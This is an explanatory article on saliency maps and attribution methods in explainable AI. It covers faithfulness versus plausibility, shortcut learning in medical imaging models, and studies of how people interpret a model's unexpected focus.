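# Designing explanations that match human expectations of what a model should attend to

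## What does it mean to say where a model is looking?

Explainable AI is a field of machine learning that develops ways to present a model's behaviour in terms people can follow. Its explanations usually describe feature importance, meaning which parts of an input mattered for an output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that this type of explanation was the most common. For images, feature importance is normally shown as a coloured overlay on the picture.

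A user might upload a picture of a dog on a lawn to a classifier that names the animal in a photograph and is nearly always right. The classifier correctly outputs "dog", but the overlay highlights the grass and leaves the dog dark. The user now has a reason to doubt a classifier that has worked on nearly all the photographs tried so far. The designer can leave the overlay as it is and lose some of that user's confidence, or replace it with something more reassuring, such as an overlay on the dog, and risk telling the user something false about the classifier. An odd-looking overlay may also come from a fault in the method that drew it rather than a fault in the model, and Nauta and colleagues point out that people cannot tell which by visual inspection.

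Every pixel of the photograph enters the computation, so a model can't literally look at the grass and miss the dog. It helps to distinguish the *focus*, the parts of an input that an explanation shows as important, from the *dependence*, how much the model's output changes when a part of the input changes. Users tend to assume that the focus shows dependence, but the method used to compute the focus determines whether it does.

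### Attribution and saliency maps

An attribution scores each part of an input (a pixel, a region, a word) by how much it contributed to the output. For a model $f$ and an input $x$ with $d$ parts, an attribution method returns $d$ numbers, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. Colouring the image or text according to these numbers produces a saliency map, which is what the dog's owner was looking at.

Occlusion and gradients are two of the many ways to get the numbers. Occlusion means covering a patch of the image, running the model again and recording how far the score for "dog" falls. A gradient is the rate at which the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. Because occlusion makes a much larger change to the image than a gradient considers, a patch can matter a great deal by one measure and little by the other. Occlusion also requires choosing what to fill the patch with, such as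 black, grey, a blur or a piece of another photograph.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey this family of methods and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort, because each has to fix what an absent part means or what the input is compared with. These assumptions have a large practical effect. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods put the parts in the same order. It therefore helps to know which method produced an explanation before worrying that it highlights the grass.

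For image classifiers the method is often Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional neural networks. Such a network slides small learned filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex, such as parts of objects, but the grid still records where they are in the picture.

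The calculation starts from the score $y^c$ for the class in question, here "dog", before the network turns its scores into probabilities. For each feature map $A^k$, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell $(i,j)$ of the grid and averages over the $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The result is a single weight for the feature map, large if more of that pattern would push the "dog" score up. The next step adds up all the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets whatever comes out negative to zero:

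$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a grass-texture map has weight 2, a snout map has weight 0.1 and a fence map has weight −1. A lawn cell with grass activation 3 gets $2 \times 3 = 6$. A snout cell with snout activation 4 gets 0.4. A fence cell with fence activation 2 gets −2, which ReLU turns into 0. Enlarging this grid to the size of the photograph gives a saliency map with a bright lawn and a faint snout.

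Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only evidence in favour of the class, reasoning that negative cells probably belong to other classes. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well. The grid is also coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they mainly used, so the map can show a region such as a lawn but not a detail as small as a blade of grass.

The same paper compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images, which gives a measure of how closely such a map tracks dependence. The rank correlation was 0.254, against 0.168 to 0.220 for three earlier methods. This supports the claim that Grad-CAM did better than its predecessors, but the correlation is still too weak to justify a designer treating the map as a measurement of dependence.

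Still, a map can be accurate even when it highlights something people think the model should ignore. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on validation pictures from the same source, but was only 82% accurate on the test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the training pictures were 78% men for doctors and 93% women for nurses. Such bias is one of several reasons a model may focus on something that looks irrelevant, and a map that better matched human expectations would have hidden it. After the researchers balanced the training set, accuracy was 90% on a more balanced test set.

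*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a different method, LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model. LIME greys out random sets of image regions, or drops random words from a text, and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attributions.

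### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, seem to offer an easier way to tell where a model is looking. They process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer they update a token's representation by taking a weighted average over the representations of other tokens. These weights, called attention weights, are positive, add up to one, and can be read directly from the model. Colouring a sentence by them shows how tokens were weighted in these averages, but does not necessarily show what the model used.

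There are two problems with that. First, an attention weight gives the share of a token's representation that goes into the mixture, but later steps of the computation may use much of that contribution or none of it. Second, after the first layer, the representations being mixed no longer stand for single words. The representation at the position of "dog" already contains information from its neighbours, so a high weight on that position is not a high weight on the word itself. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes how this mixing increases with depth until final predictions are hard to trace back to particular input tokens.

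Most of the early evidence comes from older and simpler networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence, with a single attention layer on top. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the change in output when a word was left out. The average correlation with gradients was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts, where 0 means no correspondence and 1 means perfect agreement. They also searched for different attention weights that would barely change the output, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste", while an alternative set emphasized "was" and gave effectively the same prediction.

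When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that handles each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. That fits the second problem above, because attention follows importance better when the representations have not yet blended, and transformers blend them at every layer.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights inside trained text classifiers and reached the milder conclusion that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, not a fail-safe one. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation. They found that even when a search produced alternative weights, those weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, which suggests that the original weights had captured something useful. *Attention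 Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Neither side showed that the weights alone reveal what a model depends on, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise judges raw weights to be insufficient evidence of causal importance. Whichever side is right, designers need to check attention weights as they would any other saliency map.

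### Faithfulness and plausibility

Checking an explanation requires a standard, and the two in use are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model depends on. *Plausibility* is how well it agrees with what people expect or find convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) made roughly this distinction and noted that an explanation can have either property without the other. Its example is a separate text generator that learns from explanations people wrote. The output will sound right, but nothing ties it to the model's computation.

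The overlay on the grass is not plausible, though it might be faithful. An overlay on the dog would be plausible, but a viewer can't tell by looking whether it is faithful. A few sensible-looking maps therefore don't prove that a method works, although people often present them as proof, including in research papers. One in three of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed offered no other evidence. People also disagree about whether designers should aim for plausibility at all. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

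Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they use proxies. The best known is the deletion test from *RISE* (2018), which removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the saliency map ranks as most important, and records the model's probability for the class after each removal. If the map has identified the pixels the model depends on, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels back, most important first, so a good map produces a quick rise and a large area. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) removed 5% of the pixels at a time up to 45%, filled the gaps with the average colour, and compared each map with random noise. They also criticise both tests, mainly because images with so many pixels replaced are unlike those the model was trained on.

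For plausibility one needs a region that people have marked as relevant. The measure is then the share of the map's total attribution that falls inside it:

$$\text{share} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) calls this relevance mass accuracy. The name can mislead, because when people draw the region, a high value shows that the map agrees with those people, not that it describes the model accurately. *RISE* makes the same objection to all scoring against human-drawn regions, arguing that such scoring cannot establish whether the map shows the true cause of the output.

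The share of a map's attribution that falls inside the expected region can be very low even when the model performs well. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour in MRI scans and compared its Grad-CAM maps with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. For pituitary tumours, the ordinary version of the network was right 94.87% of the time, but only 3.21% of the map's attribution lay inside the tumour. The researchers do not conclude that the network ignored the tumour. The share measures only how well the map matches the outline, and finding out what the network depended on takes a different test.

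### The dog in four patches

An invented example shows how much the two standards can differ. The photograph of the dog is divided into four patches: face, ear, grass and sky. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. Deleting the face lowers this by 0.05, the ear by 0.03, the grass by 0.40 and the sky by 0.01. For simplicity, we assume that these effects add up when several patches are deleted, which isn't guaranteed in real networks. When people are asked what makes this a picture of a dog, they mark the face and the ear.

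We can now score three maps. One puts all its attribution on the grass, another puts all of it on the face, and the third spreads it over the patches in proportion to the falls just given. The deletion test removes patches in order of attribution, breaking ties in the order face, ear, grass, sky.

| Map | Fall after deleting its top patch | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Share inside the marked region |
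|---|---|---|---|
| All on the grass | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0% |
| All on the face | 0.05 | 0.69 | 100% |
| In proportion to the falls | 0.40 | 0.51 | 16% |

No order of deletion gives an area below 0.51, so the grass map has the best possible faithfulness score on this test, but it scores zero on plausibility. The face map has a perfect plausibility score, but deleting the patch it highlights hardly changes the classifier's output. The proportional map scores 16% on plausibility because the face and ear contribute 0.08 of the total of 0.49. The deletion test gives it the same score as the grass map, since the test uses only the order of the patches, not how much attribution each one receives.

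The two scores need not disagree. Suppose the numbers for face and grass are swapped in a second classifier, so that deleting the face lowers its output by 0.40 and deleting the grass lowers it by 0.05. The face map now gets an area of 0.51, and its share stays at 100%. The same map is accurate for the second classifier and badly misleading about the first, and a user who sees only the map cannot know which classifier produced the answer.

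## Why can an accurate model's focus look irrelevant?

Akter and colleagues trained a network that recognised pituitary tumours reliably, even though its Grad-CAM maps highlighted areas almost entirely outside the tumours. There are four common reasons for such a mismatch. The network may use a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but fails when conditions change. It may use a real sign of the disease that radiologists don't know about or don't value. The map may misrepresent what the network used. Or the map may mark the right place without showing which property of that place matters, such as its texture or outline, so the viewer sees nothing of interest there.

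Designers need to find out which reason applies because the fixes differ. For example, retraining might stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but retraining a model to ignore a real sign of disease would make it worse.

### Shortcuts

The brain scans in that experiment come from a public dataset of 3,064 images. Each image is a single slice from a patient's full scan, and *QuickTumorNet* (2020) reports that the dataset's creators chose slices in which the tumour was large. The choice of slice can therefore hint at the tumour type. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so a slice that shows one well also shows the anatomy at that level. A network could identify the tumour type from that anatomy without using the tumour itself.

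*Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* (Wallis and Buvat, 2022) traced a bias in the dataset to this kind of selection by radiologists. The model reached high accuracy even when it was given no information about the tumour itself. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language.

More recent networks trained on the same data behave similarly. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, tested 44 trained networks on scans with parts blanked out. The networks' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracies for the three tumour types, was between 0.36 and 0.48 with only the tumour visible and between 0.80 and 0.93 with everything except the tumour visible. Guessing would give about 0.33.

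Li and Oluwadare warn that the networks had trained on whole scans, so the blanked-out ones were unfamiliar. That could explain much of the poor result on isolated tumours, but it is a less convincing explanation of the good result on the rest of the scan, since unfamiliar images would normally lower accuracy. However, a blanked-out tumour leaves a hole that still shows its position and outline, and the surroundings might also reveal the scanner, the hospital or even the patient. The experiment doesn't show which of these clues the networks used, but it makes it quite possible that Akter and colleagues' maps correctly highlighted areas outside the tumour.

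The best-documented shortcuts in medical imaging come from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system from the same kind of data. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, and the positive images were 408 that another project had gathered from scientific publications and websites. A network could therefore use any systematic difference between the two collections, medical or not, to tell positives from negatives.

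The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the small markers that label the patient's left or right side.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the markers affected the output. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image given the positive-style marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Here the odd-looking maps had correctly shown a fault in the model.

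The model also relied on real signs of disease. The same researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones. This network changed the markers and image borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does. A model can use both shortcuts and real signs of disease, so finding one doesn't rule out the other.

### Signals that people did not know or value

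Pathologists grade breast cancer by assessing a small number of tissue features under a microscope. *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (Beck, Sangoi and colleagues, 2011) described a program called C-Path that measured 6,642 features instead. Some described the epithelium, the tissue in which the cancer arises, and others described the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells. The researchers used these measurements to model how long patients would survive.

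Many of the most useful features were in the stroma. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, Beck said that a model built from stromal features alone predicted outcomes better than one built from epithelial features alone, and as well as one that used both. "Currently, pathologists don't look at the stroma at all," Daphne Koller, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Computerized Pathologist Grades Breast Tumors and Predicts Outcomes*.

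C-Path measured features that its designers had defined, so people could see what it was using without a saliency map. If a neural network had learned to use the same features, its saliency map would have highlighted the tissue around the cancer, and a pathologist in 2011 could reasonably have thought that was a mistake.

There are good reasons to think it wasn't one. The model's scores were associated with survival in two independent groups of patients, 248 from the Netherlands and 328 from Vancouver, and the association didn't depend on the clinical factors doctors already used. That is much stronger evidence than good results on held-back images from a single hospital. It didn't prove that the program would help patients, and the newsletter SciBX (2011) listed a prospective trial at several centres among the next steps. A later study, *Reactive Stroma as a Transversal Prognostic Biomarker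 for Metastasis in Breast Cancer*, used different methods and also linked the stroma to outcomes, in this case the spread of the cancer, whatever its molecular subtype.

### Why test accuracy can't separate a shortcut from a valid signal

Suppose that a classifier labels lumps in scans as malignant or benign, and that its saliency maps highlight the tissue around the lump. It has learned to answer "malignant" whenever that tissue contains a certain feature. At hospital A, where all the data come from, the feature appears in 94% of malignant cases and 6% of benign ones, and half of the lumps are malignant. Its accuracy on new scans from hospital A is then

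$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.94) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.06) = 0.94$$

The calculation doesn't depend on what the feature is. It might be a change that malignant lumps cause in the surrounding tissue, or a mark left by a biopsy needle, if doctors at hospital A usually biopsy suspicious lumps before the scan. The accuracy is 94% in both cases, and it would still be 94% with a million test scans, because a larger sample from hospital A only gives a more precise estimate of how the classifier performs there.

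Suppose hospital B scans everyone before any biopsy. If the feature is a needle mark, it never appears, so the classifier labels every lump benign and its accuracy falls to 50%. If the feature is a change caused by the lump, it should be about as common as before, and accuracy should stay near 94%.

Testing on held-out data therefore can't reveal a bias that runs through the whole dataset. It can also mislead when a dataset contains several images of each patient. Li and Oluwadare compared two ways of dividing the brain scans. One kept all of a patient's slices on the same side of the split, and the other allowed them to fall on both sides, so a network could be tested on patients it had seen in training. The second gave balanced accuracies 3 to 5 percentage points higher. The networks' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, which would make the results look even more trustworthy.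 Keeping patients separate is worth doing, but radiologists still selected the test slices in the same way as the training slices.

ZME Science describes a study in which models used knee X-rays to predict whether people avoided beans, with 63% accuracy, or beer, with 73%. The models could also predict the patient's sex and the clinic that had taken the X-ray, which gave them many indirect ways to reach an answer. Avoiding beans or beer is such a strange thing to predict from a knee X-ray that nobody would mistake the accuracy for medical insight. That mistake is easier to make with a label like cancer, because a real sign of cancer could plausibly appear in an unexpected place.

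### Maps that are wrong about the model

A map can be misleading because it is too coarse. Akter and colleagues used scans of 384 by 384 pixels and computed Grad-CAM from a layer that shrinks each side by a factor of 32, leaving a 12 by 12 grid in which each cell covers 1,024 pixels. A small tumour fits into a few cells, and enlarging the grid spreads its attribution over the neighbouring tissue. Even a network that used only the tumour could therefore score poorly on the share of attribution inside the outline. Coarseness probably isn't the whole explanation for the pituitary maps, though. Blurring would usually leave the brightest point on or near the tumour, but that point fell inside the tumour in only about 7% of scans.

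Coarse maps can also make a model's focus look more relevant than it is. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, which are clinically relevant. A finer, gradient-based map of the same model highlighted similar areas, but also heart-monitor wires, tubes and writing on the image. A designer who looked only at Grad-CAM could have missed these possible shortcuts.

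A more basic fault of some methods is that their maps depend mostly on the picture and hardly at all on the model. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines. Its output looks like a sensible explanation because objects have outlines, but for a given image it would be the same for every classifier.

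The *randomisation test* of Adebayo and colleagues (2018) checks whether a saliency map depends on what the model learned. It compares the trained model's map with the map produced after the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are replaced with random ones. Random weights erase that learning, so if the map stays nearly the same, it can't have been showing what the model learned. Another version retrains the model on shuffled labels and checks whether the map changes. Akter and colleagues note that some saliency methods barely respond to either change.

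A sound explanation method can produce a map that looks wrong to people. Wang and Wang took an image classifier with random weights, which was right about 0.1% of the time, and altered each photograph imperceptibly to push the classifier's output towards the correct answer. Its accuracy rose to 99.96%, while a trained version of the same network got 72.23% on the original photographs. Grad-CAM highlighted the objects precisely for the trained network but produced far less convincing maps for the random one. The random network was using something people couldn't see, so even a good map of what it used wouldn't necessarily highlight the object.

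### Places that are right but hard to interpret

Saliency maps show which part of an image a model relies on, but often what matters is which features it uses there. If the overlay covers a dog's flank, the model might be using the texture of the fur, its colour or the curve of the body, and the map would look the same in each case.

In a recent medical example, *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer’s disease MRI dataset* (2025) trained the same type of network on brain scans with and without skull-stripping, in which software removes the skull from the image, as researchers often do before analysis. It also trained networks on versions in which every point was either black or white, which removes the shades of grey that distinguish one kind of brain tissue from another. These networks were about as accurate as the others, so the outline of the brain was enough for the task, without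 tissue texture.

A network trained on ordinary scans could still use texture, so the researchers also compared the saliency maps of the different networks. The journal version, *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, concludes that skull-stripping pushes networks towards using brain volume. A doctor who saw the edge of the brain highlighted might find nothing abnormal in the tissue there and decide that the model's focus was irrelevant, when the model was using the brain's shape.

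The case also shows that a shortcut can be hard to distinguish from a valid signal. Brain volume is a well-established measurement in Alzheimer's disease, so it makes some sense for a model to use it. The researchers still call it a shortcut, because the crisp outline comes partly from the software and a different way of removing the skull might change it. *An Unexpected Confounder* also found that networks use brain shape to classify scans, in that case scans from different databases.

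### How to find the cause

The randomisation test is a sensible first step because it needs no new data. If the map hardly changes when the weights are random, the designer should switch to another explanation method and leave the model alone for now. If the map does change, the method has met only a minimum requirement, since it can respond to the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

The next step is to alter the highlighted region and measure how the output changes. Replacing the region with realistic material, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers, is better than blacking it out, since a black patch may itself disrupt the model's prediction. Making the same replacement elsewhere in the image then provides a comparison.

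On the deletion test, where lower is better, Akter and colleagues' maps scored 0.07 for pituitary tumours and 0.69 for meningiomas, another type of tumour in the dataset. The low pituitary score could mean that those maps were excellent guides to what the network used, or that the network predicts meningioma whenever an image is badly damaged. The second explanation would keep the probability high for meningiomas and low for pituitary tumours no matter which pixels were missing. The insertion test, which starts from an empty image, gives this explanation some support, with scores of 0.96 for meningiomas and 0.43 for pituitary tumours. Deleting a different region of the same size would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

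The comparison region should also have the same shape as the highlighted region. Wang and Wang found that deleting random pixels reduced one network's accuracy faster than deleting the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This may only mean that deleting thousands of scattered pixels damages the whole image, while deleting one solid region leaves the rest intact.

A model's focus can also look irrelevant because of which output is being explained. Wang and Wang altered a simple digit classifier so that the top left pixel added the same large amount to the score of every digit. That pixel then had the highest attribution in every image, but the classifier's answers and its accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same. If "7" scores 5 and "1" scores 3, adding 10 to both raises the scores without changing which is higher. Explaining the probability of a class, or the gap between the scores of two classes,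 is therefore safer than explaining the raw score of one.

If altering the region has no more effect than altering the comparison region, the map is probably wrong about the model, and the designer should again look for a better method. If the effect is clearly larger, the model depends on something in the region. Changing one property at a time, such as smoothing out the texture while keeping the outline, can show what that is. If viewers couldn't have seen that property from the map, the model may not need to change, but the explanation should show what the model is using as well as where.

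The last step is to test the model on data from another source, ideally one where the suspected shortcut is absent. A fall in accuracy suggests a shortcut, but it could have other causes, such as the second hospital defining the disease differently. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the gap in performance remained. It also remained when they tried simpler models.

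A model can be accurate at another hospital and still rely on a shortcut, because some shortcuts work in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either collection. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model could gain accuracy just by recognising sex. It is therefore worth repeating the test on groups in which the suspected shortcut can't help, such as men only.

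### A worked example

Suppose the lump classifier, which focuses on the surrounding tissue, depends mostly on that tissue and slightly on the lump. The table gives invented results for two versions of this example. The designer suspects that the classifier is relying on needle marks from biopsies. Hospital B scans everyone before a biopsy, and some of hospital A's scans happen to have been taken before one.

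| Check | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between maps before and after randomising the weights | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fall in probability of "malignant" when benign tissue replaces the highlighted tissue, hospital A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Fall when the replacement is elsewhere in the scan, hospital A | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy, all test scans from hospital A | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy, hospital B | 58% | 92% |
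| Accuracy, hospital A scans made before a biopsy | 60% | 93% |
| Fall when benign tissue replaces the highlighted tissue, hospital B | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The first four rows are identical. The map changes almost completely when the weights are random, and replacing the highlighted tissue affects the classifier far more than replacing tissue elsewhere. The map is therefore a reasonable guide to what the classifier depends on, but nothing so far shows whether that dependence is good.

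In version 1, the classifier was using needle marks as a shortcut. Its accuracy collapses at hospital B, which alone might reflect a different scanner or a different kind of patient, but it also collapses on hospital A's own scans from before a biopsy, where the scanner is the same. Replacing the highlighted tissue in hospital B's scans makes almost no difference, which is consistent with the needle marks being absent there.

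The designer should fix the model or the data, for example by retraining the classifier so that it no longer relies on the marks, or by collecting scans made before biopsies. In the meantime, the designer should not show users a more reassuring map. DeGrave and colleagues similarly recommend training on data that hospitals have collected and processed in the same way as the data the finished system will receive.

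In version 2, accuracy does not drop in either group of scans without needle marks, and the classifier still depends on the surrounding tissue at hospital B. That rules out the biopsy explanation and makes a valid signal the most likely explanation, as with the stroma in breast cancer. The designer should then keep both the model and the map, and help users understand why the surrounding tissue matters. Both hospitals could still share some other shortcut, so if doctors will rely on the classifier, it would be sensible to test it at a third hospital and ask pathologists to examine the tissue.

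## How do people react to a focus they did not expect?

The designer of the lump classifier could try it at a second hospital and swap tissue between scans, but a doctor using it usually sees only a scan, an answer and a highlighted patch beside the lump. That unexpected focus might change what the doctor thinks the model will answer for this scan, or how accurate they think it is in general. Researchers have mostly studied these two reactions separately, and they have a precise theory only for the first.

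### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tried to predict what a person will conclude from a particular saliency map. They propose that people first assume the AI decides as they would. When people see the map, they compare it with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and their guess about the AI's decision shifts towards the answer whose imagined map looks more like the real one.

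Suppose a person sees a picture $x$ and a map $e$, but not the AI's answer, and has to guess whether the answer was class $c$ or a rival class. The theory describes the guess with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is the prior, the probability the person gives to $c$ before seeing the map. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, measures how probable it is that the person would have offered this map to explain $c$. The sum runs over both classes, so the two final probabilities add up to one.

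The likelihood depends on how similar the map is to $e^P$, the map that people draw for class $c$:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}(e, e^P))\big]$$

It is highest when the two maps are identical and falls exponentially as they diverge. The exponential comes from Shepard's law of generalisation, a result in cognitive science about how readily people extend what they know about one thing to something similar. The decay rate $\lambda$ is the only parameter Yang and colleagues fitted to their data. When it is larger, small differences between maps change people's minds more.

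For similarity they use the cosine, which multiplies the two maps together pixel by pixel and divides by their overall sizes:

$$\mathrm{sim}(e, e^P) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, e_i^P}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e_i^P)^2}}$$

This equals 1 if both maps distribute their attribution over the pixels in the same proportions, and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

The dog on the lawn can serve as an invented example, with "sheep" as the rival class and a decay rate of 5. Without a map, the person gives a probability of 0.8 that the AI answered "dog". The overlay then turns out to cover the grass. Its similarity to the map the person would draw for "dog" is 0.2, but its similarity to the one for "sheep" is 0.6, because the person would expect a pasture to count towards "sheep". The likelihoods are $5\exp(-5 \times 0.8) = 0.092$ for "dog" and $5\exp(-5 \times 0.4) = 0.677$ for "sheep", so

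$$P(\text{dog} \mid e, x) = \frac{0.092 \times 0.8}{0.092 \times 0.8 + 0.677 \times 0.2} \approx 0.35$$

The person now thinks the AI probably answered "sheep". If it answered "dog", the map has led the person to change a right guess to a wrong one and predict an error the AI did not make. If it did answer "sheep", the person has correctly predicted its mistake. The person reasons the same way in both cases because they have no other information.

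With two classes, the formula multiplies the prior odds by $\exp[\lambda(\mathrm{sim}_c - \mathrm{sim}_{\text{rival}})]$, so the similarities affect the odds only through their difference. The table shows the results for three possible overlays on the same photograph.

| Overlay covers | Similarity to map for "dog" | Similarity to map for "sheep" | Probability of "dog" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
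| The grass | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| The dog's face | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| A corner of the sky | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.80 |

The overlay on the sky is the strangest of the three, but it doesn't change the person's guess. According to the theory, people predict an error when a map seems to support a different answer, not just because it looks odd.

### How well the theory predicted people's guesses

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs and ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, which labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photograph, participants chose which of two labels the AI had given it. One was the true label. The rival label was the AI's answer if that answer was wrong, or a class the AI easily confuses with the true one if it was right. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. Separate groups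 of 65 and 72 people marked the important regions for the true and the rival label, and the researchers averaged their drawings to make the expected maps.

In 73% of trials, people who saw no maps predicted that the AI would choose the true label, but it had done so for only about a third of the photographs. This gap is partly due to the researchers deliberately including many of the AI's mistakes. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that people expect images that are easy for them to be easy for the AI.

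The maps helped people predict the AI's mistakes. On photographs the AI had got wrong, the share of correct predictions rose from about 0.33 to 0.47, which is still slightly worse than a coin toss. On photographs it had got right, the share fell slightly, from about 0.86 to 0.83. Averaged over all the photographs, accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, but it fell on 33 of the 89.

The theory reproduced this pattern without any information about whether the AI was right. Across photographs, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual shares of correct guesses was 0.86. The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, but not this one. The correlation also somewhat overstates the theory's success, because the prior came from the group without maps, whose guesses already predict fairly well what people guess with a map.

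A stricter test compares the full theory with a version that uses only the prior and ignores the saliency map. The changes that Yang and colleagues report imply that this version has a mean squared error of about 0.035, which the full theory lowered by 0.014, or roughly 40%. So the comparison with imagined maps explains part of how people respond to a saliency map, but far from all of it. When the researchers replaced the exponential with a curve that doesn't fall steadily as maps become less similar, the theory did no better than the prior-only version.

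The drawings are open to question because the two groups had different instructions. For the true label, people had to enclose the object, but for the rival label they had to enclose what they believed "the robot" had attended to. The expected map for "dog" in such a study therefore shows where the dog is, which may not be quite what people think an AI should use.

### Expecting the model to be right

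People also overestimated a model's accuracy in a study with a different task. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar photographs and whether the network had got them right. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph they were judging. Participants had to apply what they had learned to a new picture, which made this a harder test of *simulatability*, meaning how well people who have seen explanations can predict a model's outputs.

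The maps raised the share of correct predictions from 55.1% to 60.7%, a barely significant difference statistically. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. They predicted its successes fairly well but fewer than half of its errors. The researchers caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about each kind of outcome.

The maps did change what people thought the network was using. Features that a map could highlight, such as legs or an outline, made up 84% of those participants listed after seeing maps, compared with 55% without them. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may also draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting, which can affect the output but can't be highlighted on a map. So people do learn from a saliency map, but noticing that the legs matter is far from enough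 to predict what the network will do with a horse seen from the front.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and found similarly mixed results. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 26 found a benefit in at least some condition, 14 found harm and 33 found no effect, with some studies counted more than once. In tasks about the AI, such as predicting its answers, the maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, and often made no difference or did harm when it was right. Yang and colleagues found the same asymmetry. When people classified the images themselves with the AI's help, the pattern reversed, and maps were useful only if the AI was correct.

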